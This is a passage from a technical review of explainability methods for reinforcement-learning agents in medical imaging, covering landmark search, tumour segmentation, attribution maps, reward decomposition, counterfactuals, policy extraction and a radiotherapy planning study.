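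A high Q-value at such a point is a contradiction that a reviewer can detect without knowing where the landmark is. Suppose one step of the loop brings the agent r pixels closer to the landmark and the next takes it r pixels further away. If the agent keeps alternating, its discounted total is:

r − 0.9r + 0.81r − 0.729r + … = r / 1.9

A single step can bring the agent at most one pixel closer, so the return from the loop is at most 1/1.9, or about 0.53. A prediction above 4 is more than seven times what the agent will get by following its own policy, so at least some of the network's Q-values must be wrong.

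A low Q-value is much weaker evidence that the position is right, because it comes from the same network that chose the moves. If the agent stops at a structure that resembles the landmark, the network may well predict that almost no distance is left. In the test on missing landmarks, the heart agents had learned from short-axis images, which cut across the heart, but the 100 test images were long-axis views. The high Q-values could therefore have been a response to the unfamiliar view rather than to the missing landmark. Ghesu and colleagues don't report how often the Q-value exceeded 4 when the landmark was present.

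Another check is to run the search from many starting points. In randomly chosen test images, typically more than 90% of the possible starting points led to the landmark. Software can repeat this on a new patient's scan and count how many searches end in the same place, although they could all end in the wrong place. Other researchers use the spread of Q-values to measure uncertainty.

A later agent searches whole CT scans for landmarks such as the centre of a kidney. In *Multi-Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time 3D-Landmark Detection in CT Scans*, Ghesu, Georgescu and colleagues start the agent on a very coarse version of the scan, with voxels 16 mm wide, and then move it to finer versions. At each scale, the search ends when the path loops back to a point it has already visited. There is no theoretical guarantee that this point is the landmark or that the loop will be short,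 but long loops were very rare in their experiments.

If a chest scan stops above the left kidney, an agent searching for that kidney tends to move down and out of the image, towards where the kidney would have been. Ghesu and colleagues tested this on 100 scans cropped to remove the point where the windpipe divides. From every starting point they used, the agent left through the correct border in at least 97% of the scans, and the average was 99.2%. The rates were about 98% for the hip bones, 92.2% for the left kidney and 90.5% for the right. The researchers attribute the lower rates for the kidneys to chest scans that end very close to these organs. The signal is therefore least reliable when a structure lies just outside the scan, which is also when a person might overlook its absence.

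False alarms seem to have been rare. When the landmark was in the scan, every search in the main test ended within 30 mm of the true position for kidneys and within 10 mm for other landmarks. It is less clear whether this is an advantage over conventional networks, which can report a low probability for every position in the scan. Ghesu and colleagues write that, in their experience, a threshold on such a probability is not always accurate, but they did not run the five conventional methods from their accuracy comparison on the cropped scans.

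The exit path, unlike the final position alone, suggests a way to test whether the agent has learned where the kidneys lie relative to the lungs. If it has, it should leave through the bottom of a scan when an auditor removes everything below the chest, and through the top when the auditor removes everything above the pelvis.

### Comparing search strategies

In 2019, Alansary and colleagues compared several versions of these landmark agents on fetal ultrasound, heart MRI and brain MRI. They also ended the search when the agent began to alternate between positions, and chose the position with the lower Q-value as the result. They decided against a separate stop action because it would have made the task harder to learn, and the software would still have needed a step limit in case the agent never stopped.

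Their stopping rule depends on accurate Q-values, but standard deep Q-learning tends to overestimate them. Training uses the highest of several noisy estimates, which is more likely to be too high than too low. Double Q-learning reduces this bias by using one network to choose the next action and another to estimate its value. A duelling network separately estimates how good a position is and how much better each action is than the others. Alansary and colleagues compared standard deep Q-learning with each change alone and with both together. Each of the four versions was the most accurate for at least one landmark, so none was clearly best.

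Searching at several scales made a bigger difference. The table gives the mean error in millimetres for the standard version.

| Landmark | One scale | Several scales |
|---|---|---|
| Left cerebellum, fetal ultrasound | 2.78 | 3.25 |
| Right cerebellum, fetal ultrasound | 4.17 | 3.37 |
| Apex of the heart, MRI | 7.49 | 4.47 |
| Centre of the mitral valve, MRI | 8.33 | 5.73 |
| Anterior commissure, brain MRI | 3.04 | 2.46 |
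| Posterior commissure, brain MRI | 2.03 | 2.05 |

The largest gains were in the heart scans, which cover a wide area with a noisy background. Larger steps at the coarse scales also made the search four to five times faster. A staged search is a little easier to review, because a reviewer can see whether the agent lost the landmark at the coarse scale or drifted away from it at a finer one. Alansary and colleagues measured accuracy and speed but did not test whether anyone could use the paths to spot a failed search.

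### A prostate agent that departs from the guideline

Wu and colleagues' prostate agent is harder to interpret because its steps resemble a radiologist's choices. Prostate MRI images include T2-weighted images, which show the anatomy in detail, and diffusion-weighted images, which show how freely water moves through the tissue. Each of the agent's 24 actions pairs one of eight blocks of four slices with T2-weighted images, diffusion-weighted images or both. A separate network, which Wu and colleagues call a simulated radiologist, outlines the cancer.

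Of the 1,325 scans with expert outlines, 925 were used to train the simulated radiologist, 300 to train the agent and 100 to test the agent. During training, the simulated radiologist received either one of the two image types or both, chosen at random, so that it would learn to work with any of the three combinations.

| System | Mean Dice score |
|---|---|
| One pass, T2-weighted only | 0.29 |
| One pass, diffusion-weighted only | 0.38 |
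| One pass, both | 0.40 |
| Best version of the agent | 0.44 |

The gain over the one-pass network is small. Scores varied widely between patients, with a standard deviation of 0.17 for the agent, and Wu and colleagues report no significance test. The 0.44 comes from the best of six versions of the agent, the lowest of which scored 0.40, and a clinician would still have a lot to correct in the best version's output.

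The effect of each choice is unusually easy to check. The simulated radiologist's outline of a block depends only on the images, and a second visit to a block replaces the earlier outline. The final mask therefore depends only on the last view the agent used in each block, not on the order in which it visited them. A reviewer can reduce a run of ten steps to a list of eight views, one per block. The software can also run the simulated radiologist on the whole scan once for each of the three views and cut the results into blocks. This produces all 24 possible pieces of the mask, so the reviewer can see exactly what a different choice would have changed.

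The recorded steps reveal little about why the agent made a choice. PI-RADS, the standard guideline for reading prostate MRI, recommends relying mainly on diffusion-weighted images in the peripheral zone, the outer part of the gland, and on T2-weighted images in the transition zone further in. Wu and colleagues show two patients for whom the agent did the opposite, choosing T2-weighted images for a tumour in the peripheral zone and diffusion-weighted images for one in the transition zone. They write that the agent "independently developed its own optimal strategy".

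That may be true, and the tumours may really have been easier to see in the unusual view. But at least three other explanations fit the same record:

- The view may have suited the simulated radiologist, which could have weaknesses that human radiologists don't share. The agent's reward depended entirely on how well that network outlined the cancer.
- The agent may have responded to something outside the tumour. It chooses a view for a whole block of slices, which can include both zones.
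- The choice may have been an unlikely random draw, because the agent samples its actions from probabilities.

A reviewer could rule some of these out. They could check the saved probabilities to see whether the draw was unlikely, and compare the three possible outlines of the block with the expert's to see whether the choice helped the simulated radiologist. Researchers would have to ask radiologists to outline the same tumours in each view to find out whether the choice would help a person. Wu and colleagues report none of these checks, and they don't say how often the agent departed from PI-RADS across the 100 test patients. They also didn't test a simple program that always follows the guideline. If such a program also scored 0.44, the agent's departures would look much less like insight.

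The question matters in practice because Wu and colleagues suggest using the agent to guide radiologists as they mark tumours. A radiologist who followed its choice of view would be relying on a strategy that has so far helped only another network.

### Actions that a person can read

Some designers make the actions themselves easy to understand. In *MRI Reconstruction with Interpretable Pixel-Wise Operations Using Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2020) describe an agent that repairs images from faster MRI scans, which are blurred and contain false patterns because the scanner collects less data. For each pixel, the agent picks a simple operation from a list, such as a filter that enhances edges, and sets its numerical parameters. They report that it compared well with earlier methods on brain and knee images.

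An agent that chooses a filter for every pixel makes too many choices to read one by one, but if there are only a few kinds of filter, software can show the choices as a coloured map. A radiologist who notices a thin bright line in the repaired image could check the map to see whether the agent had sharpened that area, and treat the line with more caution if it had.

Li and colleagues report that the chosen operations correspond to anatomical structures, and argue that this makes the process more interpretable. The correspondence is weaker evidence of understanding than it may seem, because boundaries between tissues are edges, and an agent that responded only to sudden changes in brightness would also tend to sharpen them. Such an agent might also sharpen the false patterns in a fast scan, since these can have edges too.

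*Interactive Whole Slide Images for RL-based Tumour Segmentation* describes an agent that searches a digitised slide of lung tissue for tumour, using actions that resemble a pathologist's work at a microscope. At each step it receives a thumbnail of the whole slide and a close-up of one area, both marked with the regions it has selected so far. The simpler version has seven actions: it can move the close-up in four directions, zoom in, zoom out, or select everything in the close-up as tumour. A larger version has fifteen because it can move three different distances in each direction. Both versions normally have 80 steps.

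Every part of the final mask comes from a recorded selection, so a pathologist who finds healthy tissue in the mask can look up the step that added it and the magnification used. If the agent missed part of a tumour, the pathologist can check whether it ever moved the close-up there, which helps distinguish a region it inspected and rejected from one it never inspected. The distinction isn't perfect, because the thumbnail gives the agent a rough view of the whole slide at every step.

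The agents that used these readable actions were less accurate than conventional networks. The best agent reached a Dice score of 0.84 on 35 test slides, while a group of three conventional networks that vote on small patches of the slide scored 0.90. The gap was much larger on a boundary score, which measures how closely two outlines agree within a tolerance of 512 pixels. The agent scored 0.19 and the networks scored 0.91. A person who used the same seven actions while looking at the correct answer scored 0.91 on Dice but only 0.26 on the boundary score, so most of the agent's boundary error seems to come from selecting tissue in large squares. The agents were faster, averaging about 3 seconds per slide, compared with 37 seconds for the fastest single patch network.

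The same paper contains the clearest evidence that a human-looking route can have a mundane cause. The agent earns a reward only when a selection improves the intersection over union (IoU) between its mask and the expert's:

reward = (IoU after − IoU before) × S^(IoU before)

If a selection makes the mask worse, the reward is zero. The number S controls how much late improvements count. With S = 1, an increase from 0.2 to 0.3 earns the same reward as an increase from 0.7 to 0.8. With S = 4, the later increase earns twice as much, and with S = 256, 16 times as much.

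*Interactive Whole Slide Images for RL-based Tumour Segmentation* shows how agents trained with different values of S, a number in the reward, behave on the same slides. With S = 1, the agent quickly selects large squares that cover most of the tumour and a good deal of healthy tissue. With higher values, it spends more of its steps making small selections along the tumour's edge. At S = 256, its route resembles that of a person using the same actions. The designers produced this careful tracing by changing only S, but a pathologist who watched only this last agent might take it as a sign that the agent reasons like a colleague.

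The step limit has a similar effect. An agent trained with 20 steps makes large, coarse selections and leaves a blocky mask, while agents with 60 or 80 steps refine the edges. On the training slides, the seven-action agent's average Dice score rose from 0.84 with 20 steps to 0.89 with 80. A reviewer who didn't know about the limit might conclude that the agent could not recognise the tumour's edge, rather than reading the coarse selections as a response to a shortage of steps.

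### A record of actions and a reason for them

Software can also save and replay every calculation inside a one-pass network, but the resulting list of numbers is not an explanation. An agent's record is easier to read because it consists of positions, boxes or selections. It shows what the agent did and in what order, but not why. An explanation would have to identify what in the image or the agent's training led it to choose one action over another, and different reasons can produce exactly the same record. Some newer agents write out a justification, but it can also misrepresent the actual reasons for their actions.

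The agent that leaves a chest scan through the bottom when the kidney is missing may have learned that kidneys lie below the lungs. Or it may have learned only to move towards the bottom of the image whenever it finds nothing that looks like a kidney. Both strategies would produce the same path on ordinary chest scans, so replaying that path would not show which one the agent had learned.

An auditor could change the scan to test whether the agent relies on the anatomy or has only learned a direction. If it relies on the anatomy, it should leave an upside-down chest scan through the top, and if it has only learned a direction, it should still leave through the bottom. This test could mislead, because an agent that has never encountered an upside-down scan might wander off for some other reason. A scan of the pelvis that stops below the kidneys would be a fairer test, since the agent would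 have to move up toward them and the image would still look like one a hospital might produce.

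## Methods that explain a single decision

A replay of an agent's steps does not explain why the agent chose a particular action in a particular state. Researchers have developed several methods to explain these choices. Some produce an attribution map, often called a saliency map, which is an overlay that scores how much each part of the input contributed to an output. Others break down the reward the agent expects, change the image until the agent chooses differently, or copy the policy into rules that a person can follow. Most of this work comes from video games and board games.

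### Covering part of the image

Software makes an occlusion map by covering or blurring one small area of the image, running the network again and recording how much the output changes. It repeats this for every area and colours each one by the size of the change. If the software divided a landmark agent's 45-voxel-wide cube into blocks 5 voxels wide, it would need 729 extra runs to explain one move, which would take under a second at about a millisecond per run.

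The map depends on which change the software measures. Greydanus and colleagues blurred parts of the screen for agents that play Atari video games, then measured the change in both the whole policy and the value the network assigns to the state. In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), Iyer and colleagues masked whole objects and measured the fall in the Q-value of the chosen action.

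Both measures can highlight things that have nothing to do with the choice. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) shows this with a chess position in which the best move traps a black rook and queen. White's own queen plays no part in the trap, but removing it changes the value of the whole position, so both measures highlight it. The same error could occur with a landmark agent. Its Q-values depend on its estimated distance to the landmark, so covering a structure that the network uses to estimate distance could change all six Q-values together without changing the chosen direction.

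Puri and colleagues designed a method called SARFA (specific and relevant feature attribution) to isolate what matters to the chosen action. It first converts the Q-values into shares that add up to 1:

P(s, a) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ exp Q(s, b)

The sum runs over all the actions b. If covering an area lowers the chosen action's share, the size of the drop, Δp, counts in that area's favour. The software then leaves out the chosen action, calculates shares for the remaining actions alone, and measures how much covering the area rearranges them. This measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, is 0 if nothing changes. The final score is the harmonic mean of Δp and K, where K = 1/(1 + D):

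S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

The score is low if the area hardly affects the chosen action's share, or if it greatly rearranges the alternatives. The table shows an invented example in which an agent can move left, right or up, and chooses left.

| Covered structure | Q-values (left, right, up) | Fall in the Q-value of "left" | SARFA score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7, 2.1, 2.1 | – | – |
| Skull | 2.2, 1.6, 1.6 | 0.5 | 0 |
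| Ventricle | 2.1, 2.1, 2.1 | 0.6 | 0.25 |
| Brainstem | 2.7, 2.1, 2.9 | 0 | 0.21 |

A map based on the fall in Q-value would colour the skull almost as strongly as the ventricle, although only the ventricle affects the direction. SARFA correctly gives the skull a score of zero. It is less successful at discounting the brainstem, which affects only the Q-value of moving up, because the Q-values are so close together that D is only 0.07 and K stays near 1. Landmark agents have similarly small gaps between Q-values, so K may be of little use for them.

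It is also debatable whether SARFA should discount the brainstem at all. The agent would move up if the brainstem were covered, so a clinician who wants to know why it didn't move up would want to see the brainstem on the map.

Puri and colleagues tested the maps on 40 chess players rated between 1600 and 2000. Each player received 15 puzzles, either with no map or with a map that explained the move chosen by Stockfish, a strong chess program.

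| Map shown | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7% | 77.5 seconds |
| SARFA | 72.4% | 67.0 seconds |
| Blurring, change in policy and value | 40.8% | 71.0 seconds |
| Object masking, fall in Q-value | 24.6% | 102.3 seconds |

In these figures, the players did worse with either of the older maps than with no map. The paper's text describes the object-masking maps as marginally better than none, which contradicts its table. SARFA's advantage is large, but each puzzle had only one correct move, so a map of that move works as a hint. A clinician already knows what the agent did and needs to judge whether it was a mistake, which the chess study did not test. In the study of object masking by Iyer and colleagues, people predicted a Pac-Man agent's behaviour equally well from the maps and from plain screenshots.

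### Using the network's gradients

A gradient measures how much an output would change if an input changed slightly. Software can calculate the gradient for every pixel in a single backward pass through the network, which is much faster than covering one area of the image after another.

Grad-CAM applies this idea to the network's feature maps, which are grids that record where in the image the network has detected a particular pattern. *Visual Diagnostics for Deep Reinforcement Learning Policy Development* (2018) uses it to explain the action probabilities of a policy. For each feature map A_k, the software averages the gradient of the chosen action's probability over the whole grid. This average is the weight α_k. The software then adds up the weighted feature maps and replaces negative values with zero, an operation known as ReLU:

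Grad-CAM = ReLU(Σ α_k A_k)

Grad-CAM works on a trained network without changes, but the feature maps it uses are usually much coarser than the image. If the last feature map is 6 cells wide and covers a 45-voxel cube, each cell spans more than 7 voxels, while a landmark-detection agent may move 1 voxel at a time. Grad-CAM also replaces negative values with zero, which hides the areas that counted against the action.

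Gradients have a further weakness. Once a network is certain of its choice, a tiny change to the image may make no difference, so even the decisive area can have a gradient near zero. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017, avoid this by starting from a baseline, such as a blank image, and fading in the real image. The software adds up the gradients along the way. For an input x, a baseline x′ and an output F, the score of pixel i is:

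IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

Here α runs from 0, the baseline, to 1, the real image. The scores have a property called completeness, which means that they add up to the difference between the two outputs:

Σ IG_i = F(x) − F(x′)

If an action has a probability of 0.7 on the real scan and 0.2 on the baseline, the scores of all the pixels add up to 0.5. A reviewer can therefore calculate each organ's share of the change in probability, which is not possible from the colours of a Grad-CAM overlay.

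Completeness does not make the explanation unique, because the scores depend on the baseline. Take a toy network that multiplies two pixel values, 0.5 and 0.8, and outputs 0.4. With a baseline of zero for both pixels, each receives a score of 0.2. With a baseline of 0.5 for the first pixel and zero for the second, the first receives 0 and the second 0.4. Both sets of scores add up to 0.4, as completeness requires. Choosing a baseline for a CT scan is difficult because zero is the standard value for water, software often rescales the values so that zero means something else, and a scan filled with water or air does not represent a neutral absence of anatomy.

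### Splitting the expected reward

Reward decomposition explains a choice by what the agent expects to gain from it. The designers divide the reward into named parts before training, and the agent learns a separate Q-value for each part c. It chooses the action with the highest total:

Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

*A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes two ways to present the result. A reward difference explanation subtracts the Q-values of one action from those of another, part by part. A minimal sufficient explanation shortens this to the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. The table gives invented values for an agent deciding whether to extend an outline.

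| Part of the reward | Extend the outline | Leave it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the expert's mask | 0.35 | 0.40 | −0.05 |
| Match of the boundaries | 0.25 | 0.05 | +0.20 |
| Smoothness | −0.15 | −0.05 | −0.10 |
| Total | 0.45 | 0.40 | +0.05 |

The boundary gain of 0.20 alone outweighs the combined losses of 0.15, so it is the minimal sufficient explanation. A radiotherapy planner could see that the agent accepted a rougher outline and slightly less overlap for a better boundary, and might disagree with that trade-off. The planner would still not know what in the image led the agent to predict a better boundary.

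The method requires a reward with several meaningful parts. The contour agents described earlier have such a reward, but a landmark agent rewarded only for reducing its distance to the landmark does not. The parts must also exist during training, so the method cannot be applied to a finished agent that learned only total Q-values.

Only 55 of the 238 papers counted in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) included a user study. One line of work in the survey compares attribution maps with reward decomposition. For *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), Anderson, Dodge and colleagues recruited 124 people without training in AI to watch an agent play a simple strategy game. One group saw occlusion maps, another saw bars showing each part of the expected reward, a third saw both and a fourth saw neither. At each of 14 points, participants predicted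 which object the agent would attack before seeing its choice and any explanation. At the end they described how the agent worked, and the researchers scored their answers.

The group that saw both scored significantly higher on these descriptions than the group that saw neither (p = 0.005). When the researchers pooled the groups, seeing the bars made a significant difference (p = 0.012), while the effect of the maps was weaker (p = 0.086). Predictions, however, did not improve over time in any group, and no type of explanation was best throughout. At three of the 14 points, the group with both explanations predicted worst and the group with neither predicted best. The group with both also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined.

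The bars did help some participants find a flaw. The agent predicted heavy penalties for damaging its own side even when it attacked enemies, because it had learned its Q-values while still making random moves. Only eight participants noticed this, and all of them had seen the bars. An auditor would hope to find this sort of error in an imaging agent, although the agent in this study still played well.

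The contour agents make too many moves for anyone to read a set of bars for each one. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) combines the bars with HIGHLIGHTS, a method that selects the most important states from an agent's play, so the user sees bars only for those states.

### Images that would change the action

A counterfactual explanation shows what would have to be different for the agent to do something else. In *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Gajcin and Dusparic (2022) describe the aim as finding an input that is as similar as possible to the original but leads to a different decision. For instance, a radiologist might learn that an agent would have stopped enlarging a box around the kidney if there had been no bright spot below it.

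*GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) trains a network to edit Atari images so that the agent would take a chosen action. A second network estimates whether an edited image looks real and predicts which action the agent would take. Training rewards edits that look real and lead to the chosen action. The editing network must also turn the edited image back into the original, which discourages unnecessary changes.

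The second network only imitates the agent, so an edit that makes the network choose the intended action may not have the same effect on the agent. The agents took the intended action on 46% to 70% of the edited images, compared with 17% to 28% for an earlier method. Software can easily catch these failures by running the agent on each edited image and discarding those that don't change its action.

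Huber and colleagues then asked 81 people to identify what most influenced each of three Pac-Man agents. The average score was 0.8 out of 3 without counterfactual images, 1.18 with images from the earlier method and 1.65 with images from the new one. But the images did not help people choose the right agent for a task, and people who saw them were no more satisfied with the explanations. Huber and colleagues also cite separate studies in which participants earned 37% of the possible points with attribution maps and 60% with reward decomposition. The studies used different set-ups, so the figures can't be used to rank the methods.

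Counterfactual explanations are harder to use with medical images because an editing network could produce anatomy that no patient has, or remove a lesion along with the feature under study. Gajcin and Dusparic warn that unrealistic counterfactuals waste users' effort and erode their trust. They also argue that researchers cannot directly reuse the definition of a counterfactual from classifiers, because an agent's action may depend on its goals and plans as well as its current observations.

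An imaging agent's state includes its current result as well as the scan, so software can change the result instead of editing the anatomy, which is simpler. For example, it can move the lower edge of a box a few voxels at a time until the agent stops enlarging it. If the agent also receives its recent states, the software would have to supply a matching history, but every image would still come from a real patient.

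### Copying the policy into a decision tree

A decision tree reaches an action through a series of yes-or-no questions. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) present VIPER, which trains a tree to copy a neural network's policy. VIPER first runs the network, records its action in each state and fits a tree to these examples. It then repeatedly lets the tree choose the actions, adds what the network would have done in the states the tree reached to the examples, and fits a new tree. Without this repetition, a small error could take the tree into states for which it had no examples.

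VIPER also gives more weight to states in which a mistake is costly. The weight is the value of following the network's policy minus the Q-value of the worst action:

weight(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

This could be a poor choice for a landmark agent. The gap narrows near the target in the worked example at the start, so the tree would learn least from the moves that decide the final position.

Bastani and colleagues obtained decision trees with fewer than 1,000 nodes that played the video game Pong perfectly. For a simplified version of the game, they used verification software to search for any starting position from which the tree would lose, and found one. After lengthening the paddle slightly, they proved that the tree never loses. An attribution map cannot give this guarantee because it describes one decision at a time.

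The Pong trees received the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle, not pixels. A tree that used a landmark agent's cube as input would have 91,125 voxels to test, and a radiologist would learn nothing from a test such as whether voxel 40,012 has an intensity above 0.3. Designers could first convert the scan into measurements, such as the distance to the nearest ventricle, but a neural network would probably have to make those measurements, and its errors would affect the tree's decisions.

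A person could follow a single decision in a large decision tree even if the whole policy was too large to grasp. A balanced tree with about 1,000 nodes, for example, checks only nine conditions before each action. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects that people cannot work through the deep trees that VIPER produces, but that depends on whether they want to understand one decision or the whole policy. Smaller trees are easier to read but may perform worse. Gajcin and Dusparic describe a related type of tree that earned more reward in a Mario game as it grew deeper, but its explanations also became longer.

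A tree shows why it chose an action, but the network may have chosen the same action for a different reason. This problem disappears if the tree replaces the network, as Bastani and colleagues intended. For an imaging agent, the tree would have to be accurate enough to use on patients.

### Testing what attribution maps seem to show

An attribution map may highlight the right structure without identifying what caused the action. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) found 46 claims in 11 papers that researchers had based on attribution maps of reinforcement-learning agents. In 40 of these claims, the researchers proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, beyond describing where it focused. The researchers supported only three of the 46 claims with further experiments.

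Atrey and colleagues then tested three explanations on Atari games, using software that let them rearrange the objects in a game instead of just altering pixels. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. Agents often open a tunnel through the wall, and attribution maps highlight the area around it, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the highlighting should follow the tunnel when the bricks move sideways. Instead, it weakened when the researchers shifted the bricks left and strengthened when they shifted them right. Mirroring the whole scene, including the ball and paddle, did not produce a mirrored map either.

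The second game, Amidar, resembles Pac-Man. The maps highlighted the score displayed on the screen, so the agent might have been using it to guide its route. The researchers reset the score at intervals, replaced it with random numbers, froze it or made it count down. The agent earned less reward, by amounts that varied with the change, but the maps stayed almost the same. Correlations between the change in reward and the change in highlighting ranged from 0.04 to 0.27, and only one was statistically significant. A reviewer with only the maps could not have told which changes disrupted the agent's play.

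The third explanation, which Atrey and colleagues formed by watching the maps, was that the Amidar agent pays attention to nearby enemies in order to avoid them. They found no substantial relationship between an enemy's distance and how much the maps highlighted it, either in ordinary play or when they moved the enemies themselves.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that attribution maps are useful for forming hypotheses but cannot confirm them, partly because a blurred or covered patch creates an image unlike anything in training, and the network may react to the patch itself. They recommend stating what the agent has supposedly learned, predicting what it should therefore do, and changing the scene to test the prediction. If a map highlights the ventricle, for example, an auditor could predict that a landmark agent will end its search further to the left when the ventricle lies further to the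 left. Testing this would require realistic scans with a displaced ventricle, which are much harder to make than a new arrangement of bricks in a video game. They add that their approach would not suit repeated changes to an agent with memory, which rules out some registration agents.

Researchers have been slow to take up such tests. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still describes the use of attribution maps on these agents as mainly exploratory, and identifies only two earlier studies that analysed the maps systematically and quantitatively. In one of them, as Atari agents trained, the areas highlighted in their maps became more like those that people look at, and the agents also played better. This resemblance makes the maps more plausible but does not show that they are faithful.

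Researchers in medical imaging have more often asked whether a map points to the disease. Müller-Franzes, Khader and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, using networks that classify a whole scan in one pass. A radiologist with five years' experience rated 50 maps from each of three sets of scans, without knowing which network had produced them. The radiologist judged whether each map highlighted a slice containing the lesion and whether it pointed to the lesion's core.

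| Scans | Grad-CAM: right slice | Grad-CAM: lesion core | Transformer: right slice | Transformer: lesion core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast MRI | 23 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 26 of 50 |
| Lung CT | 14 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 49 of 50 | 28 of 50 |
| Knee MRI | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 47 of 50 | 3 of 50 |
| All | 37 of 150 | 0 of 150 | 136 of 150 | 57 of 150 |

The Grad-CAM maps came from a conventional three-dimensional network, and they were poor guides to the lesion even though the network classified scans well. Its area under the curve (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance) was 0.91 for separating scans with and without breast cancer, and 0.92 for separating malignant from benign lung nodules. The transformer is a different type of network, and its maps come from the weights it uses to combine information from different parts of the scan. Because both the network and the method of producing maps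 changed, the comparison can't separate their effects.

Only one radiologist rated the maps, and the ratings don't measure faithfulness. If a network detects cancer from a feature outside the lesion, a faithful map should highlight that feature and would receive a poor rating. A map that always highlighted the brightest lump in the breast might receive a good rating without reflecting anything the network did. But a score of 0 out of 150 is a clear failure for a clinician who hopes to use the map to find the lesion.

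### A radiotherapy agent tested at six stages of training

The closest clinical test of these methods on a reinforcement-learning agent comes from radiotherapy planning. Abrar, Jia and Chi (2025), in *New Insights into Automatic Treatment Planning for Cancer Radiotherapy*, studied an agent that plans treatment for prostate cancer. Planning software works out how to deliver the radiation, based on settings such as the weight given to sparing the rectum. The agent has 18 actions, each of which raises or lowers one of these settings by a fixed amount. After each action, the software calculates a new plan.

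The agent takes dose–volume curves as input, not medical images. These curves give the share of each structure (tumour target, bladder and rectum) that receives at least a given dose. The agent also has an internal memory of earlier steps. Abrar and colleagues used integrated gradients to divide each action's probability between the curves and the memory, with zero as the baseline for both.

The researchers saved six versions of the agent, called checkpoints, during a single training run on one patient, and tested each on 39 other cases. Because the agent chooses its actions at random according to the probabilities it assigns them, each checkpoint planned every case five times, for a total of 195 plans per checkpoint. The researchers scored each plan from 0 to 9 using a standard scoring system.

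To test whether the attributions made sense, the researchers added up the scores for each of the three structures. They compared these totals with how much the action reduced each structure's dose violations, the amount by which the plan missed its dose criteria. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 if two sets of numbers have the same proportions and 0 if they are unrelated. They weighted each action by its probability and averaged over all the steps.

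The similarity ranged from about 0.25 to 0.5 and was highest for the last three versions. The table shows how well each version planned. Step counts include only plans that reached the maximum score.

| Training steps | Plans with the maximum score, out of 195 | Average number of steps |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 143 | 22.4 |
| 120,500 | 176 | 18.0 |
| 140,000 | 190 | 16.0 |
| 160,000 | 191 | 13.7 |
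| 180,000 | 177 | 12.2 |
| 200,000 | 185 | 14.0 |

The versions with the highest similarity needed about 12 to 14 steps, compared with 22 for the earliest. They also concentrated their probabilities on fewer actions and spent fewer steps reversing earlier changes. Abrar and colleagues conclude that a well-trained agent detects dose violations in the curves and favours actions that reduce them.

The attributions also helped explain an action that a planner might otherwise have taken for a mistake. The agent often lowered the weight on the rectum when the problem was too much dose in the tumour target. In the later versions, the scores for this action came from both the target and the bladder. The planning software uses only the relative sizes of the weights, so lowering one effectively raises the others.

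Six checkpoints from one training run are limited evidence for a link between sensible attributions and efficient planning, because they are stages of a single agent. Further training could have independently raised the similarity and reduced the number of steps. The pattern is also not perfectly regular, since the checkpoint that reached the maximum score most often was neither the fastest nor the last.

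The similarity is modest. A cosine of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60° between the two sets of numbers, where 0° would be perfect agreement. When the researchers used changes in the plan's score instead of changes in dose violations, the similarity fell to a range from below 0.1 to about 0.2. They argue that dose violations better reflect the agent's decisions, partly because the similarity is higher. That reasoning is circular if the similarity is also the evidence that the agent responds to dose violations. Their independent reason is that an action can reduce a violation without immediately improving the score.

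Abrar and colleagues acknowledge that their baseline, zero input, produced almost equal probabilities for all actions early in training but not later, so the scores of different versions of the agent are not measured from the same starting point. They still expect the overall trends to hold. They also could not say what the individual numbers in the agent's memory represent, although the scores attributed part of each action to the memory.

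A direct intervention would have been more convincing, such as raising only the rectum's dose curve above its limit and checking whether the agent changed its action as the attributions predicted. The researchers suggest that planners could one day use attributions to spot an unreasonable decision and step in, but no planner took part in this study.

### Agents that work on images

There seems to be no comparable published test on an agent that handles landmarks, boxes, contours or registrations. Researchers have argued for explaining medical agents much more than they have tested the explanations. Gajcin and Dusparic argue that medical experts will be reluctant to rely on reinforcement learning without rigorous verification and understanding, but most experiments with attribution maps in Saulières's survey used Atari games. The survey lists 90 works that explain single actions and only 13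 that explain sequences of actions, although a clinician who receives a bad outline may need to know how several moves combined to produce it.

Imaging agents would be easier to test in one respect, because software can calculate the true reward for every available action on a scan that an expert has annotated. Researchers could then check whether attribution maps look different when the agent is about to make a wrong move. If the maps look the same, they would be of little use for catching errors, even if they looked sensible on successful searches.

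The spine registration agent of Liao and colleagues comes closest to a direct application, since a map of influential voxels determines its detailed crop. The map is part of the system, and no clinician has to interpret it. The agent's high success rate suggests that the crop usually contained enough of the spine to work with. Finding such a crop is much easier than explaining why the agent rotated the scan by 1° at a particular step instead of shifting it by 1 mm.

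## Uncertainty estimates that tell a clinician when to check

A clinician who receives hundreds of results can't study an explanation of each one. Software can instead estimate how uncertain each result is and refer only the most uncertain ones to the clinician, without having to explain what went wrong.

Some branches of the field hardly use such scores. Borghesi and colleagues found that none of the 41 registration methods they reviewed estimates its uncertainty for individual cases. They call this a missed opportunity rather than a barrier to clinical use, since hospitals have long relied on conventional registration programs that also lack such estimates.

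### The width of a predicted Q-value

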